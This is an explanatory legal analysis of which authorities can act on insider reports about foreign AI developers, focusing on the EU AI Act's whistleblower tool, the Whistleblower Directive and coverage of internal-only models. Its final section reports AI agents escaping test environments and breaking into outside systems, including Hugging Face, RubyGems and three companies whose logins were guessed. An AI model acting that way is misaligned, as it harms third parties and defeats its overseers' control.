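# Which authority can act on an insider's report about a foreign AI developer

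## What it takes for a foreign authority to use an insider's report

An insider report is information about a danger or a breach of law at an AI developer, sent by someone who learned it through work there, such as an engineer, a contractor who tests models or a former employee. Governments have good reason to want such reports, because the people who built a model are often the only ones who can identify its risks, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. Even the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has far more ways of gathering information than any AI regulator, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite an estimate that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits.

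The laws on such reports are mostly national. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) counts around 150 countries with some legal protection for whistleblowers and roughly 60 with dedicated, fairly comprehensive laws. Legislators mostly wrote these laws for cases where the worker, employer and regulator are in the same country. AI companies often don't fit this pattern, because a developer can train a model in one country, run it from a second and sell it in many others.

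### Three questions, and an invented case

Whether a foreign authority can use a report depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the authority may receive the report, whether any law protects the sender against dismissal or other punishment, and whether the authority can make the developer do anything.

A regulator can usually receive a report from abroad with little difficulty. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has an online tool that takes anonymous reports, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a survey by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. But an authority can use a report only if it has a law under which it can act on the information.

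Suppose a company has its headquarters in country A and trains a model there. It runs the model from data centres in country B and sells it to electricity companies in country C. Ines, one of its safety testers, works from home in country D. She finds that a persistent user can get the model to plan an attack on a power grid's control systems, and that the company has told its customers this can't happen.

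C's product regulator has the clearest use for Ines's report, because the model is on sale in C and C's law forbids sellers to mislead buyers about safety. But the test records, the managers and the master copy of the model are all in A, where only A's officials can enter the building. Officials in B could switch off the servers if someone told them about the problem. If the company sacks Ines, she will probably have to sue in D, under D's employment law.

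The law in each of those states may also fall short. D's statute might cover only people who report to an authority in D. A might have no rule against anything the company did. C can ban the model from its own market, but the model would keep running in B for users elsewhere.

### Making rules for conduct abroad, and enforcing them there

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules ("jurisdiction to prescribe") from its power to make people obey them ("jurisdiction to enforce"). A third power, to judge cases, falls between the two. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, traces the distinction to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision on the high seas that killed Turkish nationals. The court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another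 state's territory unless some rule permits it, but it left states "a wide measure of discretion" to make laws and try cases about events abroad. Kamminga thinks that wording is too generous because, on his reading of what states do, there must be a sufficient connection between the state and the event.

The EU may write a rule that binds an AI company in San Francisco, but it may not send inspectors there without American consent. Several states may make rules for the same company at once, and customary international law does not rank their claims, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains.

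A recent British dispute shows how wide the gap between the two powers can be. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, applies the Online Safety Act to any covered website that people in the UK can use. On 19 March 2026 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £450,000 for lacking proper age checks, according to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*. 4chan's lawyer responded with jokes. In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid two of the eleven fines under the Act. Four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors and three had carried on as before. These numbers come from the political site Guido Fawkes, as quoted in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able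 to recover that money".

That quotation comes from *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, so his title deserves some skepticism, and Dawes was talking about what would happen if foreign courts refused to help. Still, a federal judge in Washington has remarked, though not as part of the ruling, that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could ask American courts for protection.

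Regulators in this position fall back on controlling access to their own market. Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee that recovering money from overseas sites with no British assets can be "particularly challenging". He suggested letting Ofcom seek a court order to block a site, or cut off its British income, over an unpaid fine alone. At present Ofcom can get such an order only while the site is still breaking the rules.

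This probably applies less to AI developers than to 4chan. 4chan told the American court that it has no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad, whereas the biggest AI companies have subsidiaries, staff and paying customers in Europe. A European authority can therefore go after their assets, and the companies have a reason to stay in the European market.

Some governments also push back by passing "blocking statutes", which forbid companies to comply with another state's laws that reach beyond its borders. The EU passed one in 1996 against American sanctions. Two bills pending in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that Byrne calls censors. It is unclear whether an order about the safety of an AI model would count as censorship under either bill.

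### The links that bring a foreign company under a state's law

Establishment is the oldest link. A state can regulate companies that it incorporated, or that have their main place of business on its soil, even for what they do elsewhere. The US ban on bribing foreign officials works this way. For products, the most important link is sale, which applies wherever the seller is based. The EU AI Act relies on it heavily, through the concept of "placing on the market".

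Some states go further and claim power over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. An American court did so in 1945, in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, and European authorities have since used the same reasoning in competition cases against Google, Apple and Amazon. Kamminga notes that states still don't agree on exactly what this "effects principle" covers. It seems well suited to AI, since a model that runs in one country can break into a hospital's computers in another. But international law only permits a state to claim this power. A regulator also needs a statute from its own legislature that claims it, and American courts presume that a federal statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise.

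A company can also come under foreign law by listing its shares abroad. Companies with securities registered in the United States have duties under American securities law wherever they are headquartered. The last of the usual links is the place of work, which decides most retaliation claims.

### Why protection follows the job and product rules follow the market

If a factory in Vietnam exports toys to Britain, British safety rules apply to the toys because children in Britain will play with them. British employment law does not apply to a factory worker who knows that the paint is toxic, because her contract, wages and boss are in Vietnam, as is the court that could order the factory to take her back. Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, used the toy comparison in City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* to defend the 4chan fine, arguing that companies may not sell unsafe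 toys to British children wherever they are based, and that websites should be no different. This is a good argument for regulating the product, but it does not help the worker.

American courts have been strict about this. One example is the D.C. Circuit's *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022). Christopher Garvey, a lawyer for Morgan Stanley in Tokyo and then Hong Kong, told his superiors in New York that colleagues might be breaking US securities law. He said the bank then cut his pay and pressed him to leave, and he resigned. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. He argued that his case was domestic because the fraud affected American markets.

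The judges disagreed. They reasoned that the part of the Act Garvey relied on focuses on "regulating employment relationships" rather than punishing fraud, and Garvey worked entirely abroad under a contract governed by Hong Kong law. They accepted that the provision might bind foreign companies listed in the United States, but said it didn't follow that it covers those companies' staff in other countries. So a law can apply to a company because of its stock listing without covering most of its workforce.

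Most American courts now dismiss such claims, though at least one federal court has refused to, according to Mondaq's *DC District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*. The New Law Journal reports that British courts also start from the place of work, but make an exception for jobs with much stronger ties to Britain than to anywhere else.

The rule spares employers from having to obey several countries' employment laws for the same job, and it keeps one country's courts out of another's workplaces. But it may leave the people best placed to report without protection from retaliation. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* calls the *Garvey* ruling correct as a reading of the statute, but points out that fraud in a Hong Kong office can hurt American investors just as much as fraud in New York. Likewise,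 a dangerous model built abroad can do as much harm as one built at home. People in C benefit if Ines reports, but whether she is protected depends on D's law.

### Reporting a breach and reporting a danger

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. That works for fraud, which is always illegal, but poorly for AI. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

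Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge that would hold up in court after a disaster, but until then nobody can be sure whether the company has broken the law, so an employee who warns the government can't be sure of protection either. California's general whistleblower statute, the most important one for staff at the leading American companies, covers only reports of violations.

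Some laws also protect reports of a danger. American federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that this protection covers only government staff. According to the paper, state laws generally protect only reports of violations, with New York as the exception.

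California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings from staff at the largest AI developers, but the bar is high. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, summarises the harm as the death or injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. The damage in Bullock and Arnold's example would fall well short of $1 billion.

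Crossing a border makes this worse, because a breach is always a breach of a particular state's law. What Ines saw is illegal in C, but in A and D it may be alarming without being illegal. If D protects only people who report violations of its own law, D does not protect her, even though she has reported a real offence to the right regulator.

An insider can also lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. Existing protections tend to apply only when the worker reports on an approved topic through an approved channel, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ganz and Koch want broad protection, but the recipients they list are the Attorney General, state and federal agencies, law enforcement, regulators and members of Congress, with no mention of foreign authorities.

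### Where the developers are

Most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta in Silicon Valley, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The strongest Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, both in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI and Zhipu, both in Beijing. These Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so the server may be a computer in Lyon that the developer doesn't know about. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris.

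OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff outside the United States, with offices in London, Dublin and Tokyo, among other cities. Ganz and Koch add that many of the people who work on AI inside the United States are not citizens and risk losing their visa along with their job. The American companies do much of their computing in the United States, but they also rent capacity from cloud providers with data centres on several continents. Their users are almost everywhere, with the major exception of China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services.

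### The grid

The three questions make a grid that any cross-border case can fill in. For Ines it looks like this:

| | What usually decides it | Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Whether the authority has a law that covers the product or the conduct | C, where the company sells the model |
| Protect | Where the sender works, what the report is about and who gets it | D, but only if its law covers reports to a foreign regulator about a breach of foreign law |
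| Act | Where the company has offices, staff, money, servers or customers | A over the company itself, B over the servers, C over sales in C |

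## An employee in California who reports to the EU AI Office

Maya, a hypothetical security engineer in San Francisco, works for a company that sells a general-purpose AI model in Europe. The model is powerful enough that the EU AI Act classes it as carrying systemic risk, so Article 55 requires the company to protect it against theft. Maya finds that dozens of contractors can copy the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run it. Her managers tell her to drop the subject.

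Koivula and Koch's overview of whistleblowing under the Act uses poor cybersecurity at a provider as its example of a breach that an insider could report. The Act covers Maya's American employer because the company offers its model in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Sending the report

The European Commission opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, a website with a secure inbox, in late November 2025. The AI Office runs the tool, which the Commission describes as being for people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models, or of the AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them.

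The definition doesn't depend on where a person lives or works. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the Commission's FAQ and confidentiality policy, and explicitly states that an employee in California could use the tool. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies. It is not a neutral reviewer because it gave the Commission some advice on the tool's policies.

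The AI Office has two other forms, and neither suits Maya. Anyone may use the Complaint Tool, but the European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers. The third form, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, is for companies that build products on someone else's model, and it also requires a name.

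Besides breaches of the Act, the Whistleblower Tool accepts reports on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to its FAQ as quoted by AIWI. An insider can therefore report a danger without knowing which article, if any, it breaks, but the law on retaliation covers fewer kinds of report.

Maya can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. The AI Office can then ask her questions through the inbox, and she can answer anonymously. This is very important for technical reports, because an official reading about access permissions for the first time will probably need to ask what they mean.

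According to Pingen, the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell her within fourteen whether it is the right authority. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should tell her what it is doing about the report. AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive the reports and need the sender's consent before they give third parties anything that identifies her.

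The AI Office's confidentiality protections are mostly its own commitments. The EU's whistleblower law sets standards for how authorities must handle reports, but it defines those authorities as national ones. AIWI says the AI Office voluntarily adopted the same confidentiality standards and was the first EU-level body to do so. AIWI also says it can't verify how well they work in practice.

No policy can stop the company from guessing who made the report, though. If Maya is one of six people who complained about the contractors' access, and a month later the AI Office asks about exactly that, her managers have a short list of suspects. The Office could reduce this risk by putting the question inside a broader request, but the company could then more easily give a vague answer. The Office sent general requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI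 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What Article 87 protects

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them. The rest of the rules are in the directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019).

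The Directive defines a reporting person as someone who reports or publicly discloses a breach they learned about through their work. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, trainees, volunteers and people who work under contractors or suppliers. It also covers former employees, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. Colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report are protected too.

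The employee must have had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicions are enough, including suspicions that a breach is very likely to happen or that someone has tried to conceal one. She keeps her protection even if the investigation finds nothing. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it doesn't break the rule's wording.

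Maya's report would pass this test easily, because she has seen the list of accounts and can point to Article 55. A colleague who told the AI Office that the model seemed manipulative, without any reason to think that this broke EU law, might have no protection, even though the tool is meant for such reports, according to the FAQ.

The choice of channel causes fewer problems. The employee may go to an authority without first reporting inside the company, and a report to an EU body such as the AI Office counts the same as one to a national authority. If she reports anonymously and is later identified, she keeps her rights. Koivula and Koch explain that she may also go public and stay protected if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, although Member States have implemented this option differently.

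If the employer dismisses or demotes the employee after the report, it has to show that its decision was unrelated to the report. Remedies include reinstatement and full back pay, and some countries add damages.

All of this has applied to reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. For the first eight months of the Commission's whistleblower tool, the main safeguard was confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a Commission warning from that period that the law did not protect people whose employers retaliated over a broken non-disclosure agreement.

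The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but seems to have left Article 87 unchanged. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes the main changes and mentions none to whistleblower protection.

Under the amendment, the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. An OpenAI employee with concerns about ChatGPT, rather than its underlying model, therefore has more reason to write to the Office than to a national regulator. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, so insiders can now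 report breaches of it.

### Whether the protection reaches California

AIWI says that protection against retaliation covers people "whose contracts are governed under EU law". Koivula and Koch also write that the professional relationship "must be governed by EU law", but the two opinions are not independent, because Koch founded AIWI.

The Directive's text contains no such condition. Article 4 applies to people "working in the private or public sector" who learned of a breach in a work-related context, and its list of examples begins with the words "at least". The article doesn't mention nationality, the place of work or the law of the contract. Read on its own, it could cover an engineer in San Francisco.

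A directive tells the EU's Member States to pass laws, and an employee generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. The article on retaliation accordingly requires Member States to take the necessary measures to prohibit it. Maya would therefore need a national law that applies to a dismissal in San Francisco and a court that would hear her case.

Ireland is a good test case because OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin. It implemented the Directive by amending its Protected Disclosures Act 2014, under which a report can qualify wherever the wrongdoing happened and whichever country's law it broke. But a worker who loses her job over a report normally claims under the Unfair Dismissals Act 1977, which excludes people who ordinarily work outside Ireland. There are exceptions for people who ordinarily lived in Ireland during the contract, and for people whose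 legal home and employer's main base were both there, but Maya fits neither.

AIWI is right that Maya has no protection under EU rules, but the law of her contract is a poor explanation. Contracts come under the law of a particular country, and the EU has no general law of employment contracts. An engineer who works in Dublin for the American parent company might well have a contract that names Californian law. She would still have Irish protection because, under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a choice of law can't take away the mandatory protections of the country where an employee habitually works. Koivula and Koch reach the same result for people in the EU on foreign contracts.

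They also say that someone outside the EU is covered if she has an EU employment contract. That looks too optimistic, at least for dismissals under Irish law. An engineer who has always lived and worked in San Francisco would fall outside the 1977 Act even if the Dublin subsidiary were her employer, unless she had her legal home in Ireland. As in *Garvey*, the outcome depends mostly on the place of work. Other Member States may have different rules, so the answer could differ for a contract with a subsidiary in Paris or Munich.

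Protection is uneven even inside the EU. All Member States had passed a whistleblower law by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report found that several needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also expected some countries to be late in adding the AI Act to their laws. An engineer in Dublin or Munich should therefore check the national statute before relying on Article 87.

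### The argument that protection already existed

AIWI disagreed with the Commission about the starting date, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive covered product safety long before August 2026. If AIWI is right, an employee in Paris whose company sacked her in March 2026 for reporting a breach of the AI Act could have claimed protection at the time.

The Directive lists "product safety and compliance" among its subjects, and its recitals describe people inside the manufacturing and distribution chain as the main source of evidence about unsafe products. That reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers.

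The Directive's wording suggests that it would not cover reports of AI Act breaches without Article 87 of that Act. It protects reports about product safety when they concern EU laws listed in its annex, and it was adopted in 2019, five years before the AI Act. Its separate category of breaches "relating to the internal market" probably doesn't include the AI Act either. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate that market, but many other EU laws rest on the same power. If that were enough, the Directive would hardly have needed its list of subjects, and it would be hard to explain why legislators wrote Article 87.

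The Commission accepted a narrower version of the argument, which is correct. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's statement that some AI-related activities, particularly those linked to product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, might already be covered. For instance, an insider who reported that a chatbot was leaking customers' personal data was reporting a breach of data protection law, which the Directive already covered.

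This still matters after August 2026. If a country has been slow to add the AI Act to its whistleblower statute, an employee there would benefit from also describing the same facts as a breach of an older law. For example, Maya's contractors might be able to access customer data as well as the weights, in which case her report would also concern data protection. Including that breach wouldn't help Maya, but it would help a colleague in Europe.

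### What the AI Office can do with the report

The AI Office has had legal powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Formally, these powers belong to the Commission, which acts through the Office (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as escalating in sequence.

The process starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on its models and other compliance material. A report like Maya's helps most at this stage because the Office can then ask for specifics, such as the names of every firm whose staff could copy the weights in a particular month. If it only asked the company to describe its security, it might get back a polished description. The Office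 can also fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer, so hiding the problem would be risky.

If the developer's answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. It can also do so after its scientific panel of 60 independent experts alerts it to a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API, the interface that lets other software use it, or by other technical means, including source code. It can do all this from Brussels. In Maya's case, testing would achieve little because the model's answers don't reveal who can copy its weights, so the Office would depend on documents and on what Maya tells it.

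Under Article 93, the Office can then require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The provider can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For a company with lax security, the most likely outcome seems to be a binding promise to remove the contractors' access, with a fine if the company breaks it.

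The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for refusing to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. The Commission imposes the fines itself, which avoids the delays that arise under the EU's data protection law, where authorities in 27 countries share the work.

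These powers are still limited to the EU market. If the company leaves that market rather than protect its model's weights, the Office can't force it to protect them, and a thief who copied the weights could still use the model against Europeans.

### The people available to act

The AI Office is small for this job. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants stronger enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Her figure is probably compatible with the official's, because many staff in those two teams do other work, such as writing guidance.

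The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

A small staff makes insider reports more valuable, since one good document can save weeks of work. It also makes reports more likely to wait in a queue, because the Office has to check each one. They come from people it can't identify, who may have misunderstood what they saw.

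The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the pace of enforcement. The main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. None of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also faces political pressure to go slowly. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

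Maya can therefore expect a request for information, perhaps followed by a long correspondence. So far the public has seen no other enforcement from the AI Office. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but those incidents had already made headlines.

No use of the Whistleblower Tool has become public. The Commission hasn't published the number of reports it has received, and no coverage of its requests for information traces them to an insider. This is weak evidence that the tool is unused, because an office that promises confidentiality would not disclose a successful report either. The Commission could publish a yearly total without identifying anyone. The Directive asks Member States to send the Commission such figures about their own authorities, where they have them.

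### If the company dismisses her

If the company works out that Maya sent the report and fires her, the AI Office can't order it to take her back, make it pay her lost wages or stop it from suing her over a non-disclosure agreement. The Office has no power to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, even in Europe. A dismissed engineer in Dublin would take her case to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which decides employment disputes and would apply Irish law. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* correctly says that the Office can't protect workers in the United States, but wrongly says that its "powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation" would begin in August 2026.

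Maya couldn't expect money from the AI Office either. It pays no rewards, and any fine on her former employer would go into the EU's budget.

The AI Office can put indirect pressure on some companies through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed. Under the safety and security chapter, one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company does not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. If a signatory fired Maya, the Office could ask how that fits with the code. The question might embarrass the company, and it might make the Office look harder at everything else the company says about safety, but it would give Maya no claim in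 court.

She would have to rely on American law, and AIWI advises insiders in her position to talk to a lawyer before they send anything. Some insiders may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure.

A colleague in Europe might be a better person to send the report. The Directive covers breaches in a person's own organisation and in others they are in contact with through their work. An engineer at the Dublin subsidiary who deals with the San Francisco security team could therefore report the parent company's failings to the AI Office. If she learned through her own work that the contractors could copy the weights, she could send the AI Office the same facts as Maya and sue in Ireland if the company fired her for it.

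## A model that never left the lab: the 2026 agent break-ins and the EU's market test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation, and the models reached the production infrastructure behind Hugging Face's live service, according to Pană (2026) in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*. In a technical report in late August, OpenAI wrote that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". That line led Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, to ask whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only in-house.

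Maya's report didn't raise this question, because her company sold its model in Europe. Nobody outside OpenAI could buy the research model. If one of the model's testers had written to the AI Office, OpenAI could have argued that the Office had no authority to ask about it.

Other companies had similar accidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models, while taking a cybersecurity test, had got into three real companies' systems by guessing login details and using information it found online. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the Google case and one from May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

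### What counts as being on the market

Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers. Point (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market or put an AI system into service in the EU. Point (b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the EU.

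The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a model plus the parts that let people use it, such as an interface or access to other software. Point (a) covers a company that puts a system into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. The difference matters because Article 55's duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents apply to models.

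"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Free chatbots and API access both count. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, directly to a deployer or for the company's "own use in the Union".

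A literal reader could conclude that the Act does not cover OpenAI's research model. The legal writer Zhang Ying sets out this reading in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, technical documentation, safety tests and incident reports would become compulsory only once the company releases the model. Zhang thinks this is a loophole that exists because lawmakers had finished, static models in mind.

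### The exclusions for research

Two further provisions could exempt a laboratory model from the Act. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) applies to research, testing and development work on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

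Article 2(8) is the obvious defence for a company whose model escapes during a test, but it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accidental escape onto Hugging Face's servers fits that definition poorly, since nobody planned a trial there. A court might still decide that a company which left a test connected to the internet was no longer testing in a laboratory, but the Office would be taking a risk by relying on that argument.

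### Recital 97

The recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but can't override them. Recital 97 of the AI Act makes three points about models that a company uses itself:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.
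- General-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do.

The exception for internal processes suggests that lawmakers thought internal use could trigger the duties for models, since an exception for some internal uses would be pointless if none of them counted.

The exception is also narrower than its name suggests. Companies increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Such a company would struggle to argue that the model was not essential to its products. A company that ran a model only to test its capabilities would have a stronger claim to the exception.

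For the most powerful models, the sentence about systemic risk seems to remove the exception. But the companies can reasonably reply that the sentence covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes those still in research before release. On this view, "always" applies only to models already within the Act.

### Four arguments for covering internal use

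Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the most thorough case for covering such models. It is a memo for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo is not a neutral reader, because it is worried about companies using AI to automate their own research, but the memo discusses objections at length. Apollo's summary of the memo, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), concedes that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act.

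*Own use.* This argument has four steps:

1. A company builds its model into a system, for example a coding agent that can read files and launch experiments.
2. It makes the system available to its own staff in the EU. Because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use in the Union, the company has put the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model inside a system that its provider has put into service counts as placed on the market.
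4. Article 2(1)(a) therefore covers the model, and the duties in Article 55 apply if it carries systemic risk.

The first step is probably true of nearly every model that a company uses for real work, because a bare model can't do much. The second limits the argument to companies whose European staff can use the model. Pistillo gives the example of a system that staff in a developer's EU offices can use, but notes that it is unclear how courts will read "in the Union". The argument wouldn't cover a model that runs in California for Californian engineers.

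Critics will challenge the third step because Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting *models* into service, and it looks odd for a recital to supply what the article left out. Pistillo dismisses Recital 109 because it contradicts an article, which the EU's Court of Justice does not let recitals do. An opponent could apply the same rule to Recital 97. But Recital 109 would widen the research exemption beyond the words of Article 2(6), while Recital 97 explains what a term in Article 2(1) means.

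*Business use.* A shorter argument relies on the meaning of "placing on the market" and does not need Recital 97. The phrase requires supply for use in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's law on deforestation extends it to goods for use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company that gives its European engineers a model for their work would have placed it on the market. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

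This argument departs far from ordinary usage, since few people would say that a company had marketed a tool by letting its own staff use it. Pistillo admits this, and adds that the argument would erase most of the difference between the Act's two terms. The Commission's example supports the argument less than it seems to, because the example, read with Recital 97, can only refer to internal processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

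*Staff in Europe.* Point (b) covers deployers in the EU. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, whatever they use it for and wherever its developer is. The Dublin office of an American company would therefore be a deployer if its engineers used the company's internal coding agent.

This is the easiest of the four arguments to accept, but it achieves the least. It brings the *system* under the Act, while the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of *models*. The Act's main duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the EU postponed those rules in July. Even if the AI Office established that the Dublin office was a deployer, the Dublin office might have hardly any duties.

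Under point (c), it is enough that people in the EU use what the system produces, even if neither the model nor the system ever runs there. In the memo's example, a foreign company builds a system abroad and uses it there to automate AI research. The company then shares the results with staff in the EU, who use them in their work.

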